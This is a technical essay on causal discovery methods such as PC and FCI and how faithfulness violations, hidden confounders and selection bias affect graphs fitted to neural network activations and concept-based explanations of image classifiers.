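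2. It runs a modified greedy search that disregards the independences that determinism creates.
3. It searches exhaustively over the clusters and their neighbours to remove surplus arrows.

Up to Markov equivalence, this recovers the arrows among the variables outside the clusters and the arrows between those variables and the clusters, but generally not the arrows inside a cluster. It also requires each outside variable to have fewer direct causes in a cluster than the cluster's size minus one. If V3 = V1 + V2, for example, a fourth variable may depend on only one of the three. If it depended on two of them, one could use the sum to rewrite its equation in terms of a different two.

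An original and its copy form a cluster of two, and for a cluster of that size the condition requires that no outside variable have a cause in it. The guarantee therefore does not cover the copy example, where Y has a cause in the cluster. In the census data, the program linked age and sex to adjusted income, and occupation to unadjusted income. Nothing in the data could justify this choice, because the two income columns contain the same information.

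Inferring the arrows inside a cluster requires stronger assumptions. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Nafea et al., 2022), for instance, assumes linear equations and non-Gaussian sources of variation. Determinism can help when the graph is already known. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that knowing which variables are functions of their direct causes can make an otherwise unidentifiable effect identifiable, even if the functions are unknown.

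### Effects that cancel

Suppose A, B and C each have variance 1, with B = 0.8A + noise and C = 0.5B − 0.4A + noise. A raises C by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through B and lowers it by 0.4 directly, so A and C are uncorrelated. The correlation between B and C is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18.

PC deletes the line between A and C in its first round, before it conditions on anything, and keeps the other two lines. Because the set that separated A from C was empty, and so did not contain B, PC marks B as a collider and returns A → B ← C. The second arrow is backwards, since the true arrow runs from B to C. If the weights had not cancelled, PC would have returned a triangle of three undirected lines, which leaves every direction open.

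No other test on the same variables would reveal the error. The graph A → B ← C implies exactly the independences found in the data, and it has one arrow fewer than the true graph, so a search for the sparsest graph would also choose it. Setting A alone would not reveal the error either, because it leaves the average of C unchanged. An experiment would have to set A while holding B fixed, or set B, which changes C by 0.5 per unit.

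Knowing the order of the variables solves this problem. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, discuss a triangle like this one and point out that with a known order it is enough to test whether each weight is zero. Regressing C on A and B gives weights of −0.4 and 0.5, so both arrows appear. Knowing the order of a network's layers therefore solves the problem of cancellation, but not the problem of copies.

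Some cancellations are harmless even when the order is unknown. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a four-variable example in which the only false independence appears when conditioning on X2 and X3 together. The paper's algorithm places X3 downstream before it would run that test, so it skips the test and recovers the right equivalence class.

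### Whether training balances the weights

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has "measure zero", meaning that weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of balancing exactly. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that this matters only if systems get their parameters by random draw. People constantly use rational numbers, for example, even though these also have measure zero among the real numbers.

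Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water varies widely. External salinity affects the salt balance of a slug's cells in several ways, but the slugs have evolved ion pumps and a mantle that can seal itself, which together keep internal salinity steady over the range they normally encounter. Internal and external salinity are therefore statistically independent, even though external salinity affects internal salinity. Slugs with badly matched mechanisms died, so balanced parameters became common. Weinberger notes a similar argument by Cartwright and Hoover about policymakers who deliberately try to make two effects cancel.

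Training can also produce exact cancellation in a network. Suppose a lender trains a network to score loan applicants and penalises any correlation between the score and postcode. Let A be an index of postcode, B income and C the score. A linear score bB + aA is uncorrelated with A only if a = −0.8b. If the network uses income at all, a strong enough penalty will push the weights to this exact balance, and b = 0.5 gives the cancellation example above. Because the penalty selects these weights, the probability of drawing them at random is irrelevant.

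Ordinary training has no such penalty. The best evidence on whether it produces cancellation comes from ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zeros, an average or its output on unrelated text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, while language models recalled facts. Another attention layer then increased its effect to compensate. This was surprising because nobody ablates a model in normal use, so the ability to compensate looks like a waste of parameters.

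Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads, the units of an attention layer, on general text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its output by itself adds to the model's score for the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). If that amount is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, and on some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect.

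Only some of this self-repair is the kind of cancellation that violates faithfulness. The clearest case is what the paper calls erasure. In its example, an early component adds x to a token's score, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x, leaving 0.3x. The intact network thus has two opposing routes, much like the two routes from A to C. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, which is why the ablation seems to do so little. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. In one test on a small model, no single neuron ranked among the ten strongest repairers for more than 16% of tokens.

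A head that takes over only after an ablation is a case of overdetermination rather than cancellation, because it does not offset anything in the intact network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) treats overdetermination as a problem for interventions. Some self-repair is also a by-product of normalisation, which rescales the residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

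These experiments show that partial cancellation occurs in trained language models, but not that exact cancellation is common. An effect reduced from x to 0.3x still leaves a correlation that a large enough sample can detect.

### Near-violations

If the weight from A to C is −0.39 instead of −0.4, the correlation between A and C is 0.01. With 10,000 records, a test at the usual 5% level misses a correlation this small about five times in six, and PC then typically makes the same mistake as under exact cancellation. Andersen calls these cases apparent violations and considers them just as serious, because telling them apart from real violations generally requires knowing the graph in advance. *When Dependence Disappears* argues that nonlinear dynamical systems are prone to near-independence because of their structure.

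Enough data will reveal any correlation that is not exactly zero, but nobody can say beforehand how much is enough. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, explain this by distinguishing pointwise from uniform consistency. A method is pointwise consistent if, for each system, its probability of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if, for any given level, some sample size keeps its probability of error below that level for all systems.

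PC is pointwise consistent under its usual assumptions. But Robins and colleagues proved that the Markov condition and faithfulness are not enough for uniformly consistent causal inference when the order of the variables is unknown or common causes may be missing. The proof uses the fact that distributions from two graphs can be arbitrarily close even when the causal effect differs between them.

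Zhang and Spirtes show that PC is uniformly consistent under a stronger assumption, λ-strong-faithfulness. It requires every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to be larger than λ in absolute value. Uhler and colleagues calculated how often this assumption fails in random ten-variable graphs with an average of two neighbours per variable and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The second column below gives the approximate sample size at which a correlation of exactly λ has an even chance of being significant at the 5% level.

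| λ | Records needed | Share of systems violating λ-strong-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | about 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 4 million | about 0.7 |

An analyst can run a network on millions of inputs, more data than most biologists can collect. But even with four million records, most of these random systems still violate faithfulness.

PC gets a graph badly wrong less often than these violations occur. Ten variables have 11,520 correlations and partial correlations, and a single small one is enough for a violation, although it may make PC miss only one edge. Uhler and colleagues repeated the count using only pairs joined by an arrow and conditioning sets of the size that PC needs, and the share of violations fell slightly.

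The shape of the graph matters as well. In a tree, where only one route joins any two variables, violations come from weak arrows, and excluding small weights removes most of them. It makes hardly any difference when one variable affects many intermediate variables that all affect a last one, because so many routes can offset each other. For this shape Uhler and colleagues prove that the share of violations among p variables is at least

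1 − (1 − λ)^((p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1))

With ten variables and λ = 0.001, this lower bound is already 0.64. A network with one input, one hidden layer and one output has the same shape, but the theorem assumes random weights and independent noise in every variable, so the bound is not an error rate for trained networks.

### Parity

Some dependences cannot be detected by testing two variables at a time. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let Y be their parity, or XOR, which is 1 exactly when they differ. Learning X1 alone leaves the probability that Y = 1 at one half, and so does learning X2 alone, so all three pairs are independent. PC therefore deletes every line in its first round and returns an empty graph, even though X1 and X2 together determine Y.

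*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) lists parity, cancellation and determinism as ways a cause can appear independent of its effect. It proposes a weaker faithfulness assumption that takes triples of variables into account.

Someone who controls a network's inputs can fix this more easily by changing the input distribution, without changing the network. If each coin instead shows 1 with probability 0.6, Y equals 1 with probability 0.6 when X1 = 0 and 0.4 when X1 = 1. This restores the pairwise dependence, and PC finds the correct graph X1 → Y ← X2.

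### Weaker assumptions, added noise and coarser variables

One response to these problems is to replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption, adjacency faithfulness, which requires only that two variables joined by an arrow remain dependent whatever one conditions on. A cautious version of PC uses this assumption to find the lines, and leaves a line undirected when the evidence about a collider is mixed.

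This is useful when a variable has several parts. Suppose B consists of two unrelated neurons, A affects only the first, and C depends only on the second. A and C are independent with or without conditioning on B, although the graph is A → B → C. Ordinary PC separates A and C with the empty set, so it wrongly makes B a collider. The cautious version also checks whether conditioning on B separates them, and because it does, leaves both lines undirected. But the copy, cancellation and parity examples violate adjacency faithfulness itself, so the weaker assumption does not help with them.

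The sparsest-permutation approach builds a minimal graph for every order of the variables and keeps the one with the fewest arrows. It needs only the sparsity assumption that Li and colleagues use. Suppose A feeds B and C with weights of 0.5 each, and B and C feed D with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. A and D are uncorrelated because the two routes cancel. PC puts arrowheads at both ends of the lines B – D and C – D, which at least shows that something is wrong. The sparsest-permutation approach finds the right class, because every graph outside it with four arrows or fewer implies an independence that does not hold. The approach fails in the triangle A, B, C, where the wrong graph is sparser than the true one, and it cannot choose in the copy example, where two classes tie at two arrows each.

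Adding weak noise to the input at best turns an exact violation of faithfulness into a near one. If the analyst records the noisy input, H copies the noise too and the violation remains exact. If the analyst records the original X but feeds the network X + N, with N independent noise, H varies even when X is fixed, and Y varies with it. PC then finds the lines X – H – Y, but when N has a standard deviation of 0.1, the partial correlation between H and Y given X is only about 0.1.

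The problem remains deeper in the network, because H2 is still an exact function of H1. Separating the two requires adding noise inside the network, which is already an intervention. Strong noise also changes the distribution of inputs, and the network may behave differently on the new distribution.

Another option is to use coarser variables. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that determinism, parity or fine-tuned weights inside a group of variables need not violate faithfulness between groups. If X and its copy H are merged into a single variable, PC can find its connection to Y, but the resulting graph won't show whether X or H is the direct cause. Merging can also produce a variable with unrelated parts, such as B in the false collider above.

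Merging whole layers does not remove determinism, since H1 as a whole still determines H2 as a whole. The coarse variables must also discard information. If each layer is replaced with a single score, such as one for how polite or how long the answer will be, the score at H1 no longer determines the score at H2, and the discarded activations act as noise. Unlike the noise that PC's guarantees assume, these activations may affect several of the recorded scores at once, which would make them latent confounders.

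## Hidden common causes when only some variables are recorded

Only the input affects a deterministic network's output, so the two cannot have a hidden common cause. In the three-equation network, the outputs recorded for an input x are therefore the same as those produced by deliberately feeding in x. In a strictly layered network, a whole layer and the output are also unconfounded, because the input affects the output only through that layer. Confounding can arise when an analyst records only some of the neurons, features or human concepts, because an omitted variable may affect several of the recorded ones. PC assumes that there are no such hidden common causes.

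### Confounding by omission

Suppose half the prompts in a sample contain the token "def", which begins a function definition in the programming language Python. Let T be 1 if the token is present and 0 if not. Two features in the same layer respond to it:

A = T + R
B = T + S

R and S come from unrelated parts of the prompt. If T, R and S are independent and have equal variances, A and B have a correlation of 0.5. But neither feature feeds into the other, so setting A to a new value does not change B.

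An analyst who records only A and B and fits a DAG must choose between A → B, B → A and no arrow. The correlation between A and B rules out the graph with no arrow, but both arrows are false. Collecting more prompts would only make the analyst more certain of the correlation. Recording the common cause, T, would solve the problem, because A and B are independent given T. If B were one layer above A, the analyst could use the layer order to rule out B → A, but the fitted graph would then show A → B, even though the correlation would still come entirely from T.

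Sani and colleagues point out that anyone who explains a network through hand-picked concepts runs this risk, because they cannot know whether they have left out a concept that matters, such as the lighting in a photograph. Leaving a concept out can also hide an effect. In one of their examples, a network's score depends on three correlated features. If the analyst omits the third, the first feature's Shapley value (the credit that methods like SHAP assign to it) comes out as zero whenever that feature has its average value, although the correct value is generally not zero.

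### Ancestral graphs

A maximal ancestral graph (MAG) contains only the recorded variables, because there is no limit to how many hidden ones there might be. The marks at the ends of its edges show the causal relations. Leaving selection aside for now, a tail at A on the edge between A and B means that A causes B, directly or through other variables, and an arrowhead at A means that it does not. In A ↔ B neither variable causes the other, so they must share an unrecorded common cause.

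*A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) gives the formal conditions for a graph to be ancestral and maximal. A graph is ancestral if it has no directed loops, if A ↔ B never occurs together with a directed path from A to B, and if it meets a further condition on the undirected edges used for selection. It is maximal if any two variables without an edge between them are independent given some set of the others. The rule for reading independences from the graph is d-separation, with a collider now defined as any variable where two arrowheads meet, such as B in A ↔ B ← C.

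An arrow in a MAG is a weaker claim than an arrow in a DAG. Suppose A, B and C are features in successive layers, A affects B, B affects C, and an unrecorded token T affects both B and C. A and C are dependent through B. Conditioning on B blocks that path but opens A → B ← T → C, where B is a collider. Conditioning on recorded variables therefore cannot separate A from C, so the MAG contains A → C, although A affects C only through B. The MAG also contains B → C but does not show that T confounds B and C.

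Several MAGs can imply the same independences. Zhang notes that MAGs with the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders need not be Markov equivalent, because some shielded colliders must also match. A partial ancestral graph (PAG) represents the equivalence class. It shows an arrowhead or a tail where every member has that mark, and a circle where members differ.

| Edge in a PAG | Meaning if there is no selection |
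|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or indirectly. They may also share an unrecorded common cause. |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other. They share an unrecorded common cause. |
| A ○→ B | B does not cause A. A may or may not cause B. |
| A ○–○ B | Either may cause the other, or neither may. |

### How FCI builds a PAG

The standard program for learning a PAG is Fast Causal Inference (FCI). It begins like PC but draws fewer conclusions from each test.

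1. It finds the adjacencies with the same tests as PC, but marks every edge ○–○.
2. It finds the unshielded colliders as PC does and puts arrowheads at the middle variable of each. PC would turn both edges into full arrows here. FCI leaves circles at the outer ends.
3. It tests some pairs again. If no common causes are missing, the direct causes of one of two non-adjacent variables are enough to separate them. If some are missing, the separating set may have to include variables further away. FCI uses the arrowheads from step 2 to decide which variables to try, deletes any further edges, then resets all the marks to circles and repeats step 2.
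4. It applies rules that replace more circles. The most useful rule covers an edge with an arrowhead at B coming from A, when B is also adjacent to C, A and C are not adjacent, and B is not a collider between them. The edge from B to C must then have a tail at B and an arrowhead at C. Other rules prevent loops or use longer paths to recognise shielded colliders.

*On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery* (Zhang, 2008) gives eleven rules for FCI. The first five find every arrowhead that all members of the class share, and the other six find the remaining shared tails. According to the paper, FCI with all eleven discovers every aspect of the causal structure that facts about dependence and independence determine.

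FCI does not assume causal sufficiency, but it still assumes faithfulness, so exact copies and cancellations cause errors in FCI just as they do in PC. Sani and colleagues therefore require that no recorded feature determine another.

### A certified cause, a certified confounder and nothing but circles

With four recorded variables, the results range from very informative to useless. In the table, T is the unrecorded token.

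| True graph | Independent pairs | FCI's output |
|---|---|---|
| W1 → X ← W2 and X → Z | W1 and W2; W1 and Z given X; W2 and Z given X | W1 ○→ X ←○ W2 and X → Z |
| W1 → A ← T → B ← W2 | W1 and W2; W1 and B; W2 and A | W1 ○→ A ↔ B ←○ W2 |
| T → A, T → B, T → C and T → D | none | ○–○ between every pair |

*A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) calls the graph in the top row a Y structure. The collider W1 → X ← W2 shows only that X does not cause W1 or W2. It does not show that W1 causes X, since a hidden common cause of W1 and X would produce the same independences. But the collider can be used to test the edge from X to Z. If X and Z had a hidden common cause L, conditioning on X would open the path W1 → X ← L → Z and make W1 and Z dependent. They are independent given X, so L does not exist. The same test rules out an arrow from Z to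 X, so X must be an unconfounded cause of Z.

In a network, W1 and W2 might be two unrelated tokens, X a feature that responds to both, and Z a feature in a later layer. The residual stream makes a clean Y structure hard to find, because it can carry information about the tokens to Z without passing through X. If only W1 reaches Z by another route, FCI still certifies X → Z, because W2 and Z are independent given X and W1. If both tokens reach Z by other routes, X and Z have the same neighbours and neither token can be separated from Z, so FCI returns X ○–○ Z.

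The middle row of the table extends the "def" example. W1 is something else in the prompt that affects only A, and W2 is something that affects only B. W1 is dependent on A but not on B. If A were a cause of B, W1 would affect B as well, so A cannot be a cause of B. The same reasoning with W2 shows that B cannot be a cause of A. PC also puts an arrowhead at each end of the edge between A and B, but a DAG cannot contain such an edge, so an implementation that must return a DAG has to discard one of the arrowheads.

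In the bottom row, one omitted token drives four features and no test separates any of them, so all twelve marks are circles. If the analyst tells FCI that features in the same layer cannot affect each other, all twelve become arrowheads, which is correct. Wang, Qin and Zhou give a complete set of rules for using one class of such outside knowledge in *Sound and Complete Causal Identification with Latent Variables Given Local Background Knowledge*.

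Sani and colleagues apply FCI to classifiers of bird photographs and chest X-rays. The only background knowledge they supply is that a prediction does not affect what is in the picture, and they warn that with so little of it the result may be weakly informative. They don't consider a PAG with no definite causes a failed analysis, because it shows that the chosen features and assumptions are not rich enough to identify any. That is right, but such a PAG still doesn't explain the network.

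### Selection

Selecting which cases to record can amount to conditioning on a collider before the analysis starts. Zhang repeats the example of a randomised trial of a useless drug with unpleasant side effects. The side effects are worse in sicker patients, and patients with severe side effects drop out. Those who stay in the treatment group are therefore healthier than the control group, and they recover faster.

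Filtering prompts has the same effect. Suppose features A and B are each active in half of all prompts, independently, and a chatbot refuses a prompt whenever at least one is active. An analyst who wants to explain refusals keeps only the refused prompts. Among these, "A only", "B only" and "both" are equally common, so A and B have a correlation of −0.5. Any program that fits a graph to this sample will join them with an edge.

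*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) explains how the marks change meaning when selection is possible. A tail at A on the edge to B means that A causes B or affects which cases are kept, and an arrowhead at A means that it does neither. In the drug trial, the MAG has an arrow from treatment to recovery, although the drug has no effect on recovery, because treatment affects who stays in the study. An edge is undirected when it has tails at both ends, typically because both variables affect selection, as A and B do in the refusal example.

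Doctors cannot get back the patients who dropped out. Someone studying a chatbot can usually just run the prompts that the filter removed.

A rule that keeps a fixed number of features active resembles selection but is slightly different. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary models that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One type scores every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero, so if one feature becomes active, another must drop out. With m interchangeable features, the correlation between any two being active is −1/(m − 1), which is −1/3 for four features and about −0.0001 for 10,000. The average effect is therefore negligible in a large autoencoder, but a few features that often displace each other from the last place could have a much stronger negative correlation.

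This is confounding, because no data are discarded. The scores before the cut are unrecorded common causes of the values after it, so the correct edge is A ↔ B. Recording the scores would avoid the problem. The dependence also comes from the autoencoder, not the network, which computes without any such cut.

### Averages and ambiguous manipulation

Analysts often average a feature's activations over the tokens in a prompt to get one number per prompt. This can strengthen the correlation produced by a hidden common cause. Suppose that at each token, features A and B both equal a shared contribution from the prompt's topic, with variance 1, plus noise with variance 9 that is independent across features and tokens. At a single token their correlation is 1/10. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces the noise variance to 0.09 and leaves the topic's contribution unchanged, so the correlation between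 the averages is 1/1.09, or about 0.92.

Averaging also discards the order of events. While a chatbot is writing, feature A at one token can influence the next word, which influences feature B at the following token, which influences a later value of A. The averages of A and B then affect each other, which neither DAGs nor MAGs can represent because both forbid loops.

An average is also hard to set. Total cholesterol poses the same difficulty. It includes both LDL and HDL cholesterol, and if these affect the heart differently, the effect of raising the total depends on which one is raised. Statisticians call such a manipulation ambiguous.

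Suppose a surrogate's variable is the sum of two neurons, N1 + N2, and the output is 2N1 − N2. Raising the sum by 1 through N1 raises the output by 2, but doing so through N2 lowers it by 1. Regressing the output on the sum in observational data combines these effects into a single slope, which depends on the neurons' variances. If the neurons vary independently, the slope is 0.5 on a set of prompts where their variances are equal, and −0.25 on a set where N2 has three times the variance of N1. An arrow from the sum to the output would therefore be positive on the first set of prompts and negative on the second, even though the network is the same.

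The ambiguity disappears if the output depends on the neurons only through their sum, because every way of raising the sum then has the same effect. This suggests defining variables by grouping low-level states that have the same effect.

### Observational and causal classes

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, define the visual cause of a behaviour in this way. They treat the pixels of an image as what a feature consists of, as a table consists of atoms, and not as its causes. One cannot change the feature without changing the pixels. They then group images in two ways:

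- Two images are in the same observational class if the behaviour is equally likely among cases where each image occurs naturally.
- Two images are in the same causal class if the behaviour is equally likely after someone edits the picture to produce each image, leaving the rest of the world alone.

Their example has two hidden coins. A vertical bar appears in the image if the first coin lands heads, and a horizontal bar appears if the second does. The horizontal bar makes the behaviour more likely. The first coin landing heads also makes it more likely, but not through the image. Suppose the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the first coin landed heads.

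| Bars in the image | Probability when the image occurs naturally | Probability after editing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

There are four observational classes but only two causal classes. The vertical bar helps predict the behaviour, but adding one to an image does not change the behaviour, because the coin has already been flipped. Each observational class falls entirely inside one causal class, and Chalupka and colleagues prove that this is true of almost all distributions. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one image from each observational class.

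"Almost all" again means all except a set of measure zero. If the horizontal bar and the coin each added 0.4, an image with only a vertical bar and an image with only a horizontal bar would both correspond to a probability of 0.5, so they would share an observational class despite belonging to different causal classes. Equal contributions are plausible in a designed system. Chalupka and colleagues note that their proof suggests a close connection with faithfulness, and the earlier doubts about faithfulness apply here too. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) describes a similar grouping for the values of the effect, where confounding can also make the observational classes differ from the causal ones.

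Sani and colleagues observe that the two groupings coincide for a network's own output. The output depends only on the pixels, so it is the same whether an image occurred naturally or someone made it by editing. The groupings also coincide if the network samples its output at random, as long as the random draw is independent of how the input arose.

Suppose a network learns to predict the behaviour from these images accurately, with scores close to 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Adding a vertical bar to a blank image then raises the score by about 0.3. The bar is a spurious correlate of the behaviour, because it has no effect on the behaviour in the world, but it is a cause of the network's prediction. An analyst who dismisses the bar as spurious would therefore describe the network incorrectly.

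The coincidence has limited use because it holds for the complete input, and confounding returns when the analyst replaces the image with a list of concepts. If vertical and horizontal bars tend to occur together and the analyst records only the vertical ones, the recorded difference in scores will include part of the effect of the horizontal bars. The classes don't supply readable concepts either. For a network that sorts X-rays into two categories, each class is just the set of images the network puts in one category.

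### Effects that a PAG still determines

An effect is identifiable from a PAG if every causal graph in the class it represents gives the same formula for the effect in terms of observational data. Checking the graphs one by one is rarely feasible. In *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence*, Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues give an algorithm that works on the PAG directly. They prove that it is complete, so if it fails to identify an effect, no other method can identify that effect from the same PAG and observational data.

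Much depends on which arrows are visible, meaning that no graph in the class has a hidden common cause of the arrow's two ends. The arrow X → Z in the Y structure is visible, so the effect of setting X is simply what one observes:

P(Z | do(X = x)) = P(Z | X = x)

If W1 also reaches Z by another route, the arrow stays visible, but one has to average over W1:

P(Z | do(X = x)) = sum over w of P(Z | X = x, W1 = w) × P(W1 = w)

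The effect of W1 on Z is not identifiable in that PAG because W1 and Z may have a hidden common cause. For A ↔ B, setting either feature has zero effect on the other.

Some causal questions can be answered from a PAG even when every mark is a circle. In one such PAG, from Jaber and colleagues, every pair of the variables X, Z1, Z2 and Y is adjacent except X and Y. The algorithm still shows that once Z1 and Z2 are known, setting X gives no further information about Y.

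If an effect is not identifiable, one can still ask how large or small it could be. Suppose A and B are binary features, each is on in half of all prompts, and both are on in 37.5% of all prompts. With only these two recorded, the PAG is A ○–○ B. Forcing A on everywhere changes nothing in the prompts where A was already on, so B stays on in the 37.5% where both were on. In the other half of the prompts, B could be on always or never. The probability that B is on after the intervention therefore lies between 37.5% and 87.5%. This interval contains 75%, which is how often B is on when A is naturally on, and 50%, which is the true value after the intervention if an omitted token explains the whole correlation. The interval therefore does not show whether A has any effect.

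Larger graphs need an algorithm to find the interval. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) describes Bellot's algorithm, which calculates bounds from the PAG and the observational distribution. In *A Characterization of Latent Variable Causal Models Consistent with Observational Data*, Yang, Ejaz and colleagues train neural models to find the lowest and highest values that fit the data for a PAG, as Ejaz, Pan and colleagues did for CPDAGs. The PAG version also covers counterfactual questions about single cases. In simulations on four PAGs with three or four variables, it recovered the true bounds with little error. The number of hidden variables in the models can grow exponentially with the number of recorded ones, and Yang, Ejaz and colleagues have not tested the method on large graphs yet.

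All of these results assume the PAG is correct, and the formulas also require the exact observational distribution. Jaber and colleagues distinguish whether an effect is identifiable from how well one can estimate it, which depends on the sample and the size of the formula.

Most of this work also assumes no selection. Chen and Mooij remove that assumption with a complete algorithm that either returns a formula for the effect or reports that the effect is unidentifiable in some graph in the class. The formula uses only data from the selected cases and gives the effect among those cases. Applied to a graph fitted to refused prompts, the algorithm could show how one feature affects another among refusals, but not what makes the chatbot refuse.

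## Graphs fitted to a network's outputs

An auditor who can only query a model gets a table of inputs and outputs. How much a graph fitted to that table can establish about the model depends on where the inputs came from. If they are ordinary photographs or loan applications, the auditor can justify each arrow only from the independences in the data and prior knowledge. If the auditor altered the inputs at random, part of the table is experimental data.

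### Explaining a classifier through concepts

Sani and colleagues want to explain image classifiers in terms such as wing shape or fluid in the lung, which mean more to people than pixels do. They assume that each picture and its prediction come from this process:

Y ~ P
Zi = gi(Y, other concepts, noise)
Xj = hj(concepts, noise)
Ŷ = f(X)

Y is the true label, such as a bird's species, and P is the distribution of Y. The Zs are concepts, such as wing shape, the Xs are pixels, and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. The species affects the wing shape, which affects the pixels, and the pixels alone determine the prediction. A concept need not depend on every variable listed in its equation.

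The analyst runs FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, on the annotated concepts and the prediction Ŷ. The graph leaves out the label, the pixels and the unannotated concepts. The only background knowledge is that Ŷ does not cause any concept, so every edge that reaches Ŷ has an arrowhead there. A concept joined to Ŷ can then be a cause (→), a possible cause (○→) or only confounded with it (↔).

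### Bars, circles and triangles

Their simulation uses black-and-white pictures that may contain a horizontal bar (H), a vertical bar (V), a circle (C) or a triangle (T). The label makes both bars more likely, and a vertical bar makes a horizontal one more likely. Circles appear independently of the label and the bars. Circles and horizontal bars each make triangles more likely.

The classifier has two stages so that the true causes of its output are known. A neural network detects the four shapes, and a logistic regression predicts the label from the detections. The regression adds a weight for each detected shape to an intercept of −1.83. The weights are 1.56 for a horizontal bar, 1.28 for a vertical bar, 0.09 for a circle and 0.07 for a triangle. Sani and colleagues conclude that the prediction depends only on the horizontal and vertical bars.

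If the classifier predicts 1 whenever the sum is positive, the two small nonzero weights cannot change the predicted label. A horizontal bar alone gives −0.26, and adding a circle and a triangle raises the sum only to −0.10. With both bars the sum is about 1. The classifier therefore predicts 1 exactly when both bars are present. That rule should be right on about 78% of pictures from this process, which agrees with the 77.89% accuracy the researchers measured on 20,000 pictures.

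They then left H out of the recorded concepts, as an analyst might do by mistake. FCI correctly marked V as a possible cause of the prediction and correctly joined T to the prediction with ↔. Circles affect triangles but are independent of the prediction, so triangles cannot cause it. The background knowledge rules out the prediction causing triangles, which leaves a hidden common cause, H. Without circles in the data, FCI could have returned only T ○→ Ŷ.

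*Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) assumes causal sufficiency, meaning no hidden common causes, and treats every variable adjacent to the outcome as a direct cause of it. This saves a lot of work, because the analyst needs only the part of the graph around the outcome. But on these four variables, such a method would wrongly make triangles a cause of the prediction, because T and Ŷ remain dependent whether one conditions on C, V, both or neither.

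Even a definite arrow from a concept to Ŷ does not establish that the network responds to that concept, because the effect may run through another concept in the process that produced the pictures. For example, if another classifier ignored vertical bars and responded only to horizontal ones, with occasional random mistakes, the recorded variables would have the same independences, and FCI would return the same graph. V would be a true cause of this classifier's predictions under the assumed process, because vertical bars make horizontal bars more likely. But drawing a vertical bar on a finished picture would not change the prediction.

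### Birds and chest X-rays

For their first test on real data, Sani and colleagues used a public collection of bird photographs with 312 yes-or-no annotations per picture. They sorted species into nine groups, such as gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers, and balanced the groups to get 3,538 images. A standard image network trained on part of this set classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. They merged the annotations into 26 attributes because many combinations of the original annotations occurred rarely or never.

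The X-ray data consisted of 120 images with pneumonia and 120 whose radiology reports listed no findings, all from a much larger public collection. The data also included whether each report mentioned any of seven findings. The network classified 74.55% of 55 test images correctly.

FCI can give different graphs on slightly different samples, so they ran it on 50 resampled copies of the bird data and 100 of the X-ray data. They counted how often FCI identified each attribute as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. The most stable bird attributes included wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. The most stable X-ray attributes were atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung).

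These counts combine definite causes (→) with possible ones (○→), so an attribute can be perfectly stable even though the network ignores it. Resampling reveals errors due to the limited number of images, but not errors due to an omitted concept, which would affect every resampled copy in the same way.

The choice of X-ray controls makes this a practical concern. None of the 120 controls had any of the seven findings, so any image with an effusion must be a pneumonia case. If a network had learned to separate the two groups by some other sign, such as differences between scanners, its predictions would still correlate with effusion, and the other six findings would not fully account for the correlation. Masses and nodules were not identified as stable causes, but if they were rare among the pneumonia cases, a sample of this size could easily have missed them.

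The bird attributes have a similar problem. Sani and colleagues conclude that wing shape and wing pattern matter but wing colour does not. Their colour categories group blue, yellow and red together, so if a classifier distinguished blue wings from red ones, that would not show up as a dependence on wing colour.

The method has an advantage over explanations that highlight pixels. The researchers applied two popular tools, SHAP and LIME, to the same networks, and both mostly highlighted the bird or the lung. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the wing cannot show which of them matters. A graph of concepts can separate them if the annotations are good. The method also needs only predictions from the model.

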